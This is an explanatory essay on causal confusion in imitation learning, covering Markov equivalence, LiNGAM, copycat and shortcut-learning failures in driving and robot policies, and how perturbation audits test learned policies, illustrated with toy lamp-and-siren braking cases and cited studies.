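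The method needs many towns with different siren rates. If the rate is 50% everywhere, as in Case 3, there is no pattern to find. The independence requirement could also fail. Towns with heavy traffic might have both busier lamps and more nervous drivers, which would produce the same pattern without any siren. Karlsson and Krijthe warn against taking their assumptions for granted and note that it is generally impossible to tell from a single dataset whether hidden confounding is present.

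### What counts as the records

The second premise covers any result that depends only on the records, whether it is a statistical test's result, a neural network's output, or the opinion of an analyst who has looked only at the plots. Some procedures also use random numbers, but these don't depend on which model produced the records. The premise also covers a policy trained from scratch on the records, so querying that policy adds no information about the driver beyond what the records contain.

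The premise no longer holds once someone uses information from outside the records, such as a wiring diagram or a conversation with the driver. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference in general requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

It can be hard to notice where such information enters. Brulé points out that a table of data alone can't show whether somebody assigned a treatment at random. If a technician had switched the lamp on and off by coin toss, then 86% braking with the lamp on and 14% with it off would be strong evidence that drivers respond to it. Without that random assignment, the same rows support the siren model just as well. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to know how the rows were produced. A note in the archive can provide that knowledge, but only if the reader trusts it.

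The rest of the argument follows from the two premises by arithmetic. It applies only to pairs of models that agree on the records, and many pairs don't. For example, in Case 1, where the lamp is a noisy copy, a driver who responded only to the lamp would brake in about five of the 100 rows with a red light and the lamp off, but the recorded driver brakes in 95 of them.

### Markov equivalence

Different causal graphs can fit the same data. For example, the graphs that PC could not distinguish in Case 1 form a Markov equivalence class.

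*On the Semi-Markov Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) notes that, without hidden variables, equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables and can differ only in the directions of their arrows. The class of equivalent graphs is also finite.

*Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, graphs that imply the same independences can also produce the same covariances, so the likelihood can't distinguish them.

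Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact distribution of the records identifies the causal model only up to Markov equivalence. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for an imitator. Because the action comes last, the graphs that remain possible all agree on its direct causes, provided there are no hidden causes and the distribution is faithful to the causal graph.

The ambiguity is worse in Cases 2 and 3. The siren and lamp models of Case 3 differ in whether any arrow joins the lamp to the brake, not in its direction. With hidden variables, infinitely many models can imply the same dependences among the recorded variables. The two graphs of Case 2 imply different independences, so they aren't Markov equivalent. They fit the same records only because the wire makes both independences hold.

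*Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) shows that a hidden variable is redundant if another hidden variable already connects the variables it affects. Removing the redundant one doesn't change what observation or a wide range of experiments could reveal. For example, if a hidden fire also affected both the lamp and the driver, a single hidden cause could replace both the fire and the siren, and the prediction for do(S=1) would stay the same.

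### The causal hierarchy theorem

Cases 2 and 3 are typical in having rivals, as *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. For almost every structural causal model (all but a set of measure zero), complete knowledge of one layer leaves some question in a higher layer open.

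For any model, there is another that produces the same records but predicts a different outcome for some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021) state the same result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They also define a test as a function from a finite set of data to "accept" or "reject", which is the definition in the second premise above.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical treatment and two fair coins. In one model, the first coin decides who gets the treatment and the second decides who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival model, patients get the treatment when their coins match. Any patient whose first coin shows heads recovers. The treatment would also cure patients with tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match.

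In both sets of records, treatment and recovery are independent and half the patients recover. If doctors treated everyone, half would recover in the first model and three-quarters in the second.

When the recorded variables depend on one another, the proof uses a single hidden variable that determines them all. Even in Case 1, a hidden variable could set the light, lamp and brake together, with the frequencies in the Case 1 table. No recorded variable would then affect any other, and turning the light red by hand would leave the driver braking half the time. Faithfulness rules out this model because the independence of lamp and brake given the light would be a coincidence. Faithfulness does allow a model in which a hidden cause affects only the light and the brake, while the light switches the lamp.

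If we assume faithfulness, the records in Case 1 show that the driver doesn't respond directly to the lamp. To conclude that the driver responds to the light, we must also assume that no hidden cause connects the two. Few people would doubt this, because we know that drivers look at traffic lights, but we didn't learn that from the records.

Data can answer many causal questions once we add assumptions, such as a known graph or faithfulness, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary. It doesn't establish how plausible the rival structures are, so we need worked examples to judge that. An engineer would have to take seriously, for example, the possibility that a driver brakes for a lamp.

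### More data, larger models and simpler graphs

More rows reduce sampling error. With 1,000 lamp-on rows in Case 3, the estimate of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.011. With a million, it is about 0.0003. Both models predict 0.86, so the extra precision doesn't help determine which is true. Different kinds of data can help. A microphone would record the siren, and a town with a broken wire would supply the missing rows of Case 2.

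A larger model cannot separate these structures either, because the argument covers every function of the records, however complicated. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of data, computing time or memory allows inferences to a higher layer of the causal hierarchy from a lower one alone. Pretraining on other material may add outside knowledge, but any gain then comes from that material, not from the model's size.

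What a model does with missing rows depends on its design. Suppose we fit a linear model to Case 2 and penalise large coefficients very slightly. Because the light and lamp columns are identical, the fit divides the weight equally:

P(A=1) ≈ 0.05 + 0.45·C + 0.45·S

When the lamp is on and the light is not red, the penalized model predicts braking with probability 0.5, while the light model predicts 0.05 and the lamp model predicts 0.95. The 0.5 comes from the penalty, not from the driver's behavior.

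A preference for simpler graphs is an assumption too. In Case 3 it leads to the wrong model, because the lamp model has one arrow and no hidden variable, while the siren model has two arrows and a hidden variable. In Case 2 both graphs have two arrows, so the preference doesn't separate them.

Bayesian methods often include such a preference without stating it. When the probabilities in each model are unknown, a Bayesian puts a prior over them, and the odds between the two graphs can then shift as data arrive. But each graph can fit any table of probabilities for lamp and brake, so with smooth priors the odds settle at a finite value that depends on those priors, instead of growing towards certainty.

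### Assumptions about functional form

A more promising approach restricts the equations that the model may contain. The best-known example is LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent, non-Gaussian noise.

A small example shows how this can reveal the direction of an arrow. Let X be the lamp's brightness and Y the brake pressure, both measured from their averages. X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, as is the noise, and Y := X + noise. The last two columns show what is left over after predicting Y from X, and after predicting X from Y:

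| X | Noise | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the true direction, the leftover is 1 or −1 equally often whatever X is. In the wrong direction, it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and nonzero when Y is 0, so only the true direction leaves independent noise. If X and the noise were Gaussian, the leftovers would be independent in both directions, so the method would fail.

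Additive-noise models apply the same idea but assume that Y is a nonlinear function of X plus independent noise. Usually no equation of that form fits in the reverse direction. Chen and colleagues list both approaches among those that make discovery easier by making stronger assumptions.

The direction of causation is seldom a problem in imitation learning, because the action comes last. It is harder to tell whether a hidden cause is present. As Genin reviews in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, the LiNGAM method identifies the direction of every effect when there are no hidden causes, even if faithfulness fails. If there are hidden causes, it can still identify which recorded variables influence which others, but only if the model is faithful.

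A linear version of Case 3 shows why faithfulness matters. Let N be noise that affects only the lamp and M noise that affects only the brake:

X := N + U
Y := U + M

Here the lamp has no effect on the brake. No variation from N reaches Y, which is evidence that X has no influence on Y. But the equation Y := X − N + M gives exactly the same records, because N cancels out. In this rival structure, the lamp has an effect of 1, and N is a hidden common cause whose direct effect on Y exactly offsets its effect through X. The conclusion that the lamp has no effect therefore depends on assuming faithfulness, which rules out such a cancellation.

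Even with faithfulness, the records may not determine the size of an effect. Suppose instead that Y := X + U + M. This model produces the same records as Y := 2X − N + M, and both models are faithful. The lamp's effect is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second.

When hidden causes are possible, a method can eventually find the right direction as data accumulate, but Genin also proves that no such method can keep its probability of a wrong answer below a fixed bound at every sample size. An analyst with 10,000 rows could therefore be confident in the wrong direction and have no way to tell.

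Extra columns in the records can help identify a causal effect. Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants*, prove that one suitable proxy for the hidden cause, or one instrument, is enough in linear non-Gaussian models with hidden causes. A crude microphone might serve as the proxy for a siren. The result depends on both the extra column and an assumption about the form of the equations. The non-Gaussian part of that assumption matters because linear models with hidden causes are unidentifiable if all the underlying variables are Gaussian, as Sanjaroon and Ramazi (2025) note in *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise*.

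Analysts can partly check these assumptions. If the leftovers depend on the predictor in both directions, a LiNGAM model without hidden causes is wrong. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because an unrestricted model with a hidden cause can produce the same records as any LiNGAM model. Kaddour and colleagues point out more generally that many causal assumptions cannot be tested with the data at hand, and some cannot be tested with any data.

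None of this helps with the wire in Case 2. In a linear model of that case, the brake equals a times the light plus b times the lamp, plus noise. Since the two columns are identical, the records determine only the sum a + b, whatever distribution the noise has.

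## What happens when the imitator's own actions break the tie

If a correlate really holds everywhere, an imitator that relies on it may do no harm. In Case 2, a car that brakes for the lamp and a car that brakes for the traffic light behave identically at every junction where the wire is intact. In Case 3, the lamp is the best guide the imitator has, and an auditor who made the engineers cover it would make the car worse. The camera records no siren, so a policy that ignores the lamp agrees with the driver in half the rows, while one that brakes whenever the lamp is on agrees in 86% of them.

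This reply is correct as long as the tie holds where the policy runs and the policy's own actions don't disturb it. Roadside lamps meet the second condition, but many other features in an imitator's input depend on what the car did a moment ago.

### The brake light, frame by frame

In the table below, a pedestrian is in the road from frame 3 to frame 6, the dashboard light lags one frame behind the brake, and the imitator has learned the rule "brake when the light is on".

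| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Driver brakes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Light on, driver driving | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Light on, imitator driving | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Imitator brakes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

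On the driver's records, the rule is wrong only in frames 3 and 7. When the imitator drives, it misses frame 3 as before, but now the light in frame 4 depends on the imitator's own failure to brake, so it stays off. Putting the rule into the light's equation gives

A_t = L_t = A_{t−1} = … = A_0

so the imitator repeats its first action for the whole trip. If somebody taps the pedal once, the car brakes and never lets go.

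A policy that picks its actions at random, with the frequencies in the records, is no safer, and its failure is harder to detect. The made-up driver brakes in 29 of the 30 frames where the light is on and in one of the 570 where it is off. An imitator with those probabilities brakes about once a minute for about three seconds, as the driver does, and its light and brake coincide as often as in the driver's records. But it brakes regardless of whether a pedestrian is there. If a pedestrian steps into the road for three seconds, the imitator has about a one in ten chance of braking at all during that time.

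Replacing the expert with the imitator replaces the equation for A_t in every frame, which changes the joint distribution of everything downstream. The light still correlates with the brake, but it loses its connection to the pedestrian because that connection depended on the expert's braking.

### Ties that the expert maintains

An expert can also maintain a correlation by being good at the task. Like the driver who holds a steady 50 km/h, a driver who steers only by the distance to the lane markings can keep that distance almost constant. An imitator can then predict the driver's steering very well from the curvature of the road alone. When a gust of wind pushes the imitator's car half a metre to the right, it doesn't steer back, because its rule ignores the distance to the markings.

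The curvature predicts the steering in every environment sampled, so it is a global correlate in the strictest sense that archived data can show. But an expert drove in all of those environments, and adding more towns doesn't help if experts drive there too.

Small errors can therefore grow. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step and its errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of errors over T steps is Tε. But if one error takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, the policy may be wrong at every step that follows. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) cites a worst-case bound of T²ε for behavioural cloning. With the brake-light rule's error rate of 1/300 and a minute of 600 frames, Tε is 2 and T²ε is 1,200. This bound exceeds the number of frames, so the rule's low error rate on the records doesn't guarantee a low error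 rate during the drive.

### The evidence from 2019

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, the hopping robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit in the corner of the game screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the digit.

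All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's reward. The policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that received the digit had lower loss on held-out records but earned less reward when it played.

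The researchers planted the previous action in these tasks on purpose. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from a 2019 driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both of its policies saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out records (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
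| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse, as it would if it were copying its own past actions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings, which slightly overstates the result. The collision figures vary widely, and the table doesn't show that the policy was copying, since a longer input can hurt in other ways.

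Deleting the previous action from the input doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can often infer that action from the rest of the input. Two successive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down, and hence whether the brake was on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and proposes an adversarial training method to reduce it. The method reduced copying considerably on six standard control tasks. With camera images as input, the improvement was not significant, and the paper leaves causal confusion in image-based control as an open question.

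### Feedback or confounding?

Spencer and colleagues object to calling any of this a causal problem. They argue that the supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is the previous state and action, both of which were recorded. With nothing hidden, the expert's action has the same probabilities whether a state is observed or set by hand. Behavioural cloning will then find the expert's rule if it has unlimited data covering every combination of features and a model flexible enough to represent the rule. On this view, real policies fail because limited data or a restrictive model leaves some error, which feedback then amplifies. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on common benchmarks, and they took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

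The brake light example fits this account. In two of the 600 frames, the brake light predicts a different action from the one predicted by whether a pedestrian is present, and both times the driver acts according to the pedestrian. With enough driving data and a camera that captures every pedestrian, cloning would learn to rely on the pedestrian rather than the light.

The steering example does not fit so easily, because the records contain no rows with the car half a metre off centre. Spencer and colleagues put this in a separate category, based on how often the learner and the expert visit each state. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert, the extra error from cloning grows only in proportion to TCε. In that case, they propose correcting for the difference using a simulator and the existing demonstrations. If the learner reaches states that the expert never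 visits, no such C exists, and they conclude that someone has to ask the expert what to do there.

They also concede that a hidden common cause would produce failures even with unlimited data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show how this happens in *Shaking the foundations*, using an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on the prize's location, learns that P(prize | box opened) = 1. When the model has to choose, it can only pick a box at random, so P(prize | do(open box)) = 1/2. Yet it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, because the expert's choices in the training data were evidence of where the prize was.

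In the siren example from Case 3, this mistake becomes a feedback loop. Suppose the siren either sounds along a whole stretch of road or stays silent throughout, with equal probability. In each frame, the driver brakes with probability 0.95 if it sounds and 0.05 if it doesn't. There is no lamp, and the imitator sees only whether the car braked in earlier frames.

| Earlier frames | Probability that the driver brakes next |
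|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One, with braking | 0.905 |
| Two, both with braking | 0.948 |

These predictions about the driver are correct, because the driver's braking is evidence of a siren. When the imitator drives, its first action is a coin toss. If it brakes, it brakes again with probability 0.905, and then with probability 0.948. It ends up driving as though the coin toss were evidence of whether there was a siren. More records of the driver would make the estimate of 0.905 more precise but would not correct this error.

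Ortega and colleagues derive a remedy in which the model treats its own past actions as interventions and only its observations as evidence. The probability of braking then stays at 0.5 until the model observes something informative outside the car, such as other drivers pulling over. But calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, including that a hidden cause comes before the action, and a table of past drives doesn't supply that knowledge.

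Letting the learner act during training can partly replace this knowledge. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of training on tasks where the learner can eventually infer what the expert knew. Off-policy methods use only the expert's records. On-policy methods also let the learner act during training, so it encounters the results of its own early mistakes. The paper proves that on-policy methods are better equipped for such tasks, while off-policy methods often produce "latching", the naive repetition of past actions.

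*Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign, but which could still infer the sign from the traffic slowing down around it. In Swamy's simulated control tasks, access to its history could make a learner worse if it trained off-policy, but not if it trained on-policy. De Haan and colleagues found something similar. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which lets the imitator practise and compares its behaviour with the expert's, learned about equally well whether or not it was given the previous action. However, it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and never got above chance on the Atari games.

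The two explanations differ on whether more of the same data would fix the problem, which can be tested. More data would fix the brake-light case if the camera records every pedestrian, but it would not fix the siren case or one involving a lane position that the expert always avoids. Shao and colleagues put the cases in one framework by modelling the correlation in de Haan and colleagues' tasks as the effect of a hidden cause of both earlier states and the current action. This is mathematically convenient but obscures the difference.

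### Ties made by pooling data

The first condition of the deflationary reply, that the tie holds where the policy runs, can fail without any feedback if somebody asks a robot for a combination that nobody recorded. This matters most for generalist robot policies, which turn camera images and usually a written instruction into movements for many tasks. Their training data often come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories.

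In a simulator, Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a can of coke, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

Suppose two laboratories each record 100 demonstrations. The first mostly films from the left and mostly asks for a tissue bag, while the second mostly films from the right and mostly asks for a snack bag. Pooling their demonstrations creates a tie between camera position and the requested bag.

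| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left camera, tissue bag | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Left camera, snack bag | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Right camera, tissue bag | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Right camera, snack bag | 1 | 81 | 82 |

In the first laboratory, 90% of the demonstrations involve the tissue bag, whichever camera is running. In the second, 10% do, again regardless of camera. Camera and object are therefore uncorrelated within each laboratory, but in the pooled data the tissue bag appears in 82% of the left camera's demonstrations and 18% of the right camera's. The laboratory is a common cause of both camera and object, and it becomes a hidden one if the column recording it is dropped.

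Xing and colleagues extend their formula for the strength of the tie between viewpoint and instruction to two equally large sub-datasets that overlap. They derive the upper bound

(4 − K) / (H + 4 − K)

where H is the total variety within the sub-datasets, in bits. K adds up how much of each sub-dataset consists of viewpoints, and of instructions, that also occur in the other. It runs from 0 for no overlap, which gives the original formula, to 4 for complete overlap.

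The bound is not valid in general. The two laboratories above share both cameras and both objects, so K is 4 and the bound is zero, but the actual value is 0.32. The proof assumes that a shared viewpoint carries no information about which sub-dataset a row came from, which is true only if the viewpoint is equally common in both. The advice to make sub-datasets overlap is still sound, but the overlap also has to be balanced.

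How fragmented are real robot data? Xing and colleagues measure the diversity of a sub-dataset as

1 / average of exp(−t·‖u − v‖²)

where u and v are feature vectors of length 1, computed by pretrained networks from the opening images of two random episodes. If all the images are the same, the diversity is 1. Disparity uses the same formula with u and v from different sub-datasets. Across 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, diversity was far below that of ordinary image collections, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. With t = 20, as in their comparison, the scale exaggerates such gaps: if every squared distance rose from 0.5 to 1, the score would grow 22,000-fold. A plain count is easier to interpret. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset.

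### Testing the shortcut on robots

Xing and colleagues ran a controlled test in LIBERO, where a simulated robot arm has to move a bowl to a red plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction matter to the task, but the camera angle does not. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, trained policies on them, and tested the policies with the pairings swapped. Human raters scored each trial 1 if the robot attempted the task that had gone with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task. They call the average score the "degree of shortcut learning".

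The three policies tested included π0, which had already been pretrained on large robot datasets. All three could come to rely entirely on the camera angle, with no successes on the swapped pairings. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance. The robots stopped attempting the wrong task before they could complete the right one.

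Adding viewpoints did not always help. When the researchers increased the number from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task, the success of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero. Each viewpoint still identified the task, so it was as good a shortcut as when there were only two.

They then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras, using 20 demonstrations of one instruction from the left and 20 of another from the right. The table gives the results with cameras and instructions swapped:

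| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

These figures are rough, with ten trials per condition, but the improvement from the third object is large. It is surprising because the new demonstrations never pair either original instruction with the other camera, so the records still don't determine what the robot should do in those cases. The third object evidently made π0 more likely to generalise by following the instruction, which reflects how that network learns.

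Newer models still learn the shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO test with a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. When trained by ordinary behavioural cloning, the policy never completed the requested task from the swapped viewpoint, and its degree of shortcut learning was 0.73.

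The DILL method starts from pairs of video clips. Some pairs show the same events with a different viewpoint, background or image quality, and others show different events with the same appearance. One network learns a summary of a clip that stays the same when only the appearance changes, and a second learns a summary of the appearance. The policy is then trained to predict the first summary for the next few moments, with a further penalty for keeping information about appearance.

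DILL raised success on the swapped pairings from 0 to 0.58 and cut the degree of shortcut learning to 0.05. A version that predicted summaries of the future with appearance left in never succeeded, and its degree of shortcut learning was 0.65, so predicting the future was not enough by itself. On a real robot, DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of swapped trials, compared with 29.7% for ordinary cloning. A variant that used the present summary instead of the future one reached 83.3%, which suggests that most of the benefit in this test came from removing appearance.

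Kim and colleagues changed the viewpoints and backgrounds themselves, having decided beforehand that these should not affect the robot's actions, so this success is consistent with the limits on what records can show. They acknowledge that the method does not cover other shortcuts, such as the layout of the objects or the style of the demonstrator. They also point out that a background pattern that is irrelevant in one task may be something the robot needs to see in another.

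## What perturbing a learned policy does and does not show

When Xing and colleagues swapped cameras and instructions, their robot policies followed the camera rather than the instruction. They knew this was a mistake because they had set the tasks themselves. An auditor who has only somebody else's demonstrations has to determine separately which features the policy responds to and which features the expert responded to.

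An auditor who can run a policy can test whether it responds to the lamp by giving it the same input with the lamp on and with the lamp off, then comparing the outputs. This policy input test is a real intervention, because the auditor alone sets the lamp's value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the values plugged into an algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer, so the test doesn't need to assume faithfulness or causal sufficiency.

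Perturbing a learned policy provides no information about the expert beyond what is in the training records, because the policy was computed from those records. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drownings. Raising the ice cream sales figure in a model's input can raise its prediction of drownings, but selling ice cream does not cause drownings.

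Cheng and colleagues also work out when a model's responses do match causes in the world. They measure a feature's effect as the average change in the prediction when the feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay as they are. According to their theorem, this effect is nonzero exactly for the direct causes if four conditions hold:

- The records are faithful to the causal graph.
- The graph has no hidden variables.
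- No feature is downstream of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the records exactly.

Case 1, with the noisy lamp, can meet all four. Case 2, with the wired lamp, fails the first, and the model has nothing to reproduce for the combinations missing from its records. In Case 3, the siren is hidden. Cheng and colleagues accept a recorded "proxy" in place of a hidden cause, so they would count the fire-station lamp as a correct finding, even though switching it by hand wouldn't make the driver brake.

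The theorem also has a gap, because a direct cause can have an average effect of zero even when the records are faithful. For example, a feature might make braking more likely in half the rows and less likely by the same amount in the other half. An auditor should therefore look at the individual changes as well as their average.

### Four policies that fit the same records

In Case 2, a wire makes the lamp (S) match the traffic light (C) in every row. Four simple policies fit those records equally well:

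| The policy brakes if | Red, lamp on | Not red, lamp off | Red, lamp off | Not red, lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light is red | brake | go | brake | go |
| the lamp is on | brake | go | go | brake |
| either is true | brake | go | brake | brake |
| both are true | brake | go | go | go |

The records contain only two situations, "red, lamp on" and "not red, lamp off", and the policies agree in both. Each policy has a 5% error rate on the training rows, on held-out rows and in every town with the same wiring, so training loss, held-out loss and the loss in the worst town can't be used to rank them.

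These four are the only deterministic policies on the two inputs that fit the records this well. The records determine the best action for two of the four input combinations, and either of two actions is possible for each of the others, which gives 2 × 2 policies. An auditor can identify the policy by querying it on (C=1, S=0) and (C=0, S=1), because each of the four gives a different pair of actions.

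Neither query alone shows that the policy follows the light. If the auditor removes the lamp from the red-light rows and the policy still brakes, it could be "light", but it could also be "either", which stops at a green light whenever the lamp sticks on. Adding the lamp to rows without a red light exposes "either" but not "both", which drives through a red light when the lamp's bulb burns out. It is easy to run only the first query, because many perturbation tests only delete things.

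The number of queries grows quickly with the number of tied features. If k yes-or-no features always match, the records lack 2^k − 2 combinations. With three features, six combinations are missing and 64 policies fit the records equally well. With ten features, 1,022 combinations are missing.

A cloned policy usually outputs a probability, and the auditor should record that probability, not just whether the policy brakes. The slightly penalised linear fit to Case 2 gives 0.5 for both missing combinations, which is exactly on the border between "either" and "both", so a small change in the braking threshold would turn one into the other.

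Passing the lamp test is also not enough to make a policy good. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, call a policy π robust to confounding variables T if

P(π(o) | do(S=s, T=t)) = P(π(o) | do(S=s, T=t'))

for all values s, t and t', where o is the observation and S here stands for the causal factors. They point out that a policy that always outputs the same action satisfies this definition. A car that never brakes is perfectly insensitive to the lamp, so an audit has to check that the policy responds to the light as well.

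Even a complete set of perturbation results does not show why the driver brakes. If the driver brakes in response to the lamp, a policy that brakes only for the light has learned the wrong cue.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the general problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Changing an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, left the held-out score much the same but changed how the model behaved on specially designed tests.

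D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use a spurious feature. Case 3 is structural because ignoring the lamp lowers accuracy. Case 2 is underspecified because the "light" policy is as accurate as its rivals and the loss does not favour it. The paper links underspecification to a lack of positivity.

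Robot policies show the same problem in 2026. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulated swapped-viewpoint test of Xing and colleagues with a wider range of policies, all trained on the same data. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. Policies built on different pretrained vision-language models behaved very differently:

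- SmolVLA never took the shortcut at any of three viewpoint gaps, although it is much smaller than π0, which did.
- Replacing its vision-language model generally made results worse. PaliGemma, the model inside π0, produced the strongest tendency to take the shortcut.
- The replacement with the best average benchmark scores, Qwen2.5-VL, gave a policy with a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

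The policy could fit the data using either viewpoint or instruction, and the pretrained model influenced which one it used. SmolVLA avoided the shortcut with or without pretraining on robot actions, but only the version with that pretraining completed some of the requested tasks at each of the three viewpoint gaps.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a cheaper test that doesn't require running the robot. It compares the policy's internal state h in a swapped situation with two reference states from training, one with the same task and one with the same viewpoint:

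margin = (distance from h to task state − distance from h to viewpoint state) / distance between the two states

A positive margin means the policy's state is closer to the state that shares the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the policies' shortcut rates. All 21 involve the same pair of tasks, so the measure may work less well on other tasks.

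An audit therefore applies to one trained policy and must be repeated if the engineers retrain it with another seed or another pretrained model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) describes earlier work in which underspecification also led to substantially different explanations.

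A few rows in which a spurious correlation fails can help. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained agents on recorded actions and rewards in which a spurious correlation held most of the time. They trained several copies of a value estimator and showed the agent more of the rows where the copies disagreed. This reduced the confusion with significantly less training than uniform sampling needed. In Case 2, this method would have no such rows to sample, because the four policies agree on every row.

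### Separating the lamp from the light in an image

If the policy reads a table, the auditor can type in C = 1 and S = 0. With a camera image, the auditor has to edit out the lamp without changing the signal next to it. Features such as speed are even harder to separate, because changing a car's apparent speed between two frames requires redrawing the second frame, which also changes the distances to everything in it.

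The edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. If the auditor covers the lamp with a grey square and the policy stops braking, the square itself could be the cause. As a control, the auditor can put the same square over a patch of wall. Photographing a real junction with the bulb removed avoids the need for a square. In Case 2, however, even a perfect photograph shows a combination missing from the training data. The policy's output then depends on how it extrapolates, which may vary between junctions, so the auditor needs many test images.

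*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that masking objects changed the driving decisions of vision-language models by similar amounts whether or not the objects were causally relevant, while people changed their decisions only for relevant ones. The models may rely on irrelevant objects, or they may be reacting to the masks themselves. A comparison with masks over empty road would help distinguish the two explanations.

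Describing the change in words doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, with explicit counterfactual premises. Most either overreacted or kept to the path they had planned for the original scene. Across models, the quality of verbal reasoning was statistically uncorrelated with the planned actions, so a policy's explanation is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

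Research on image classifiers has had similar difficulties for years. In a cue-conflict test, researchers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and see which one the network names. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many standard cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. With all labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so they usually named neither. The usual score doesn't show this because it depends only on the ratio of shape accuracy to texture accuracy. A network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

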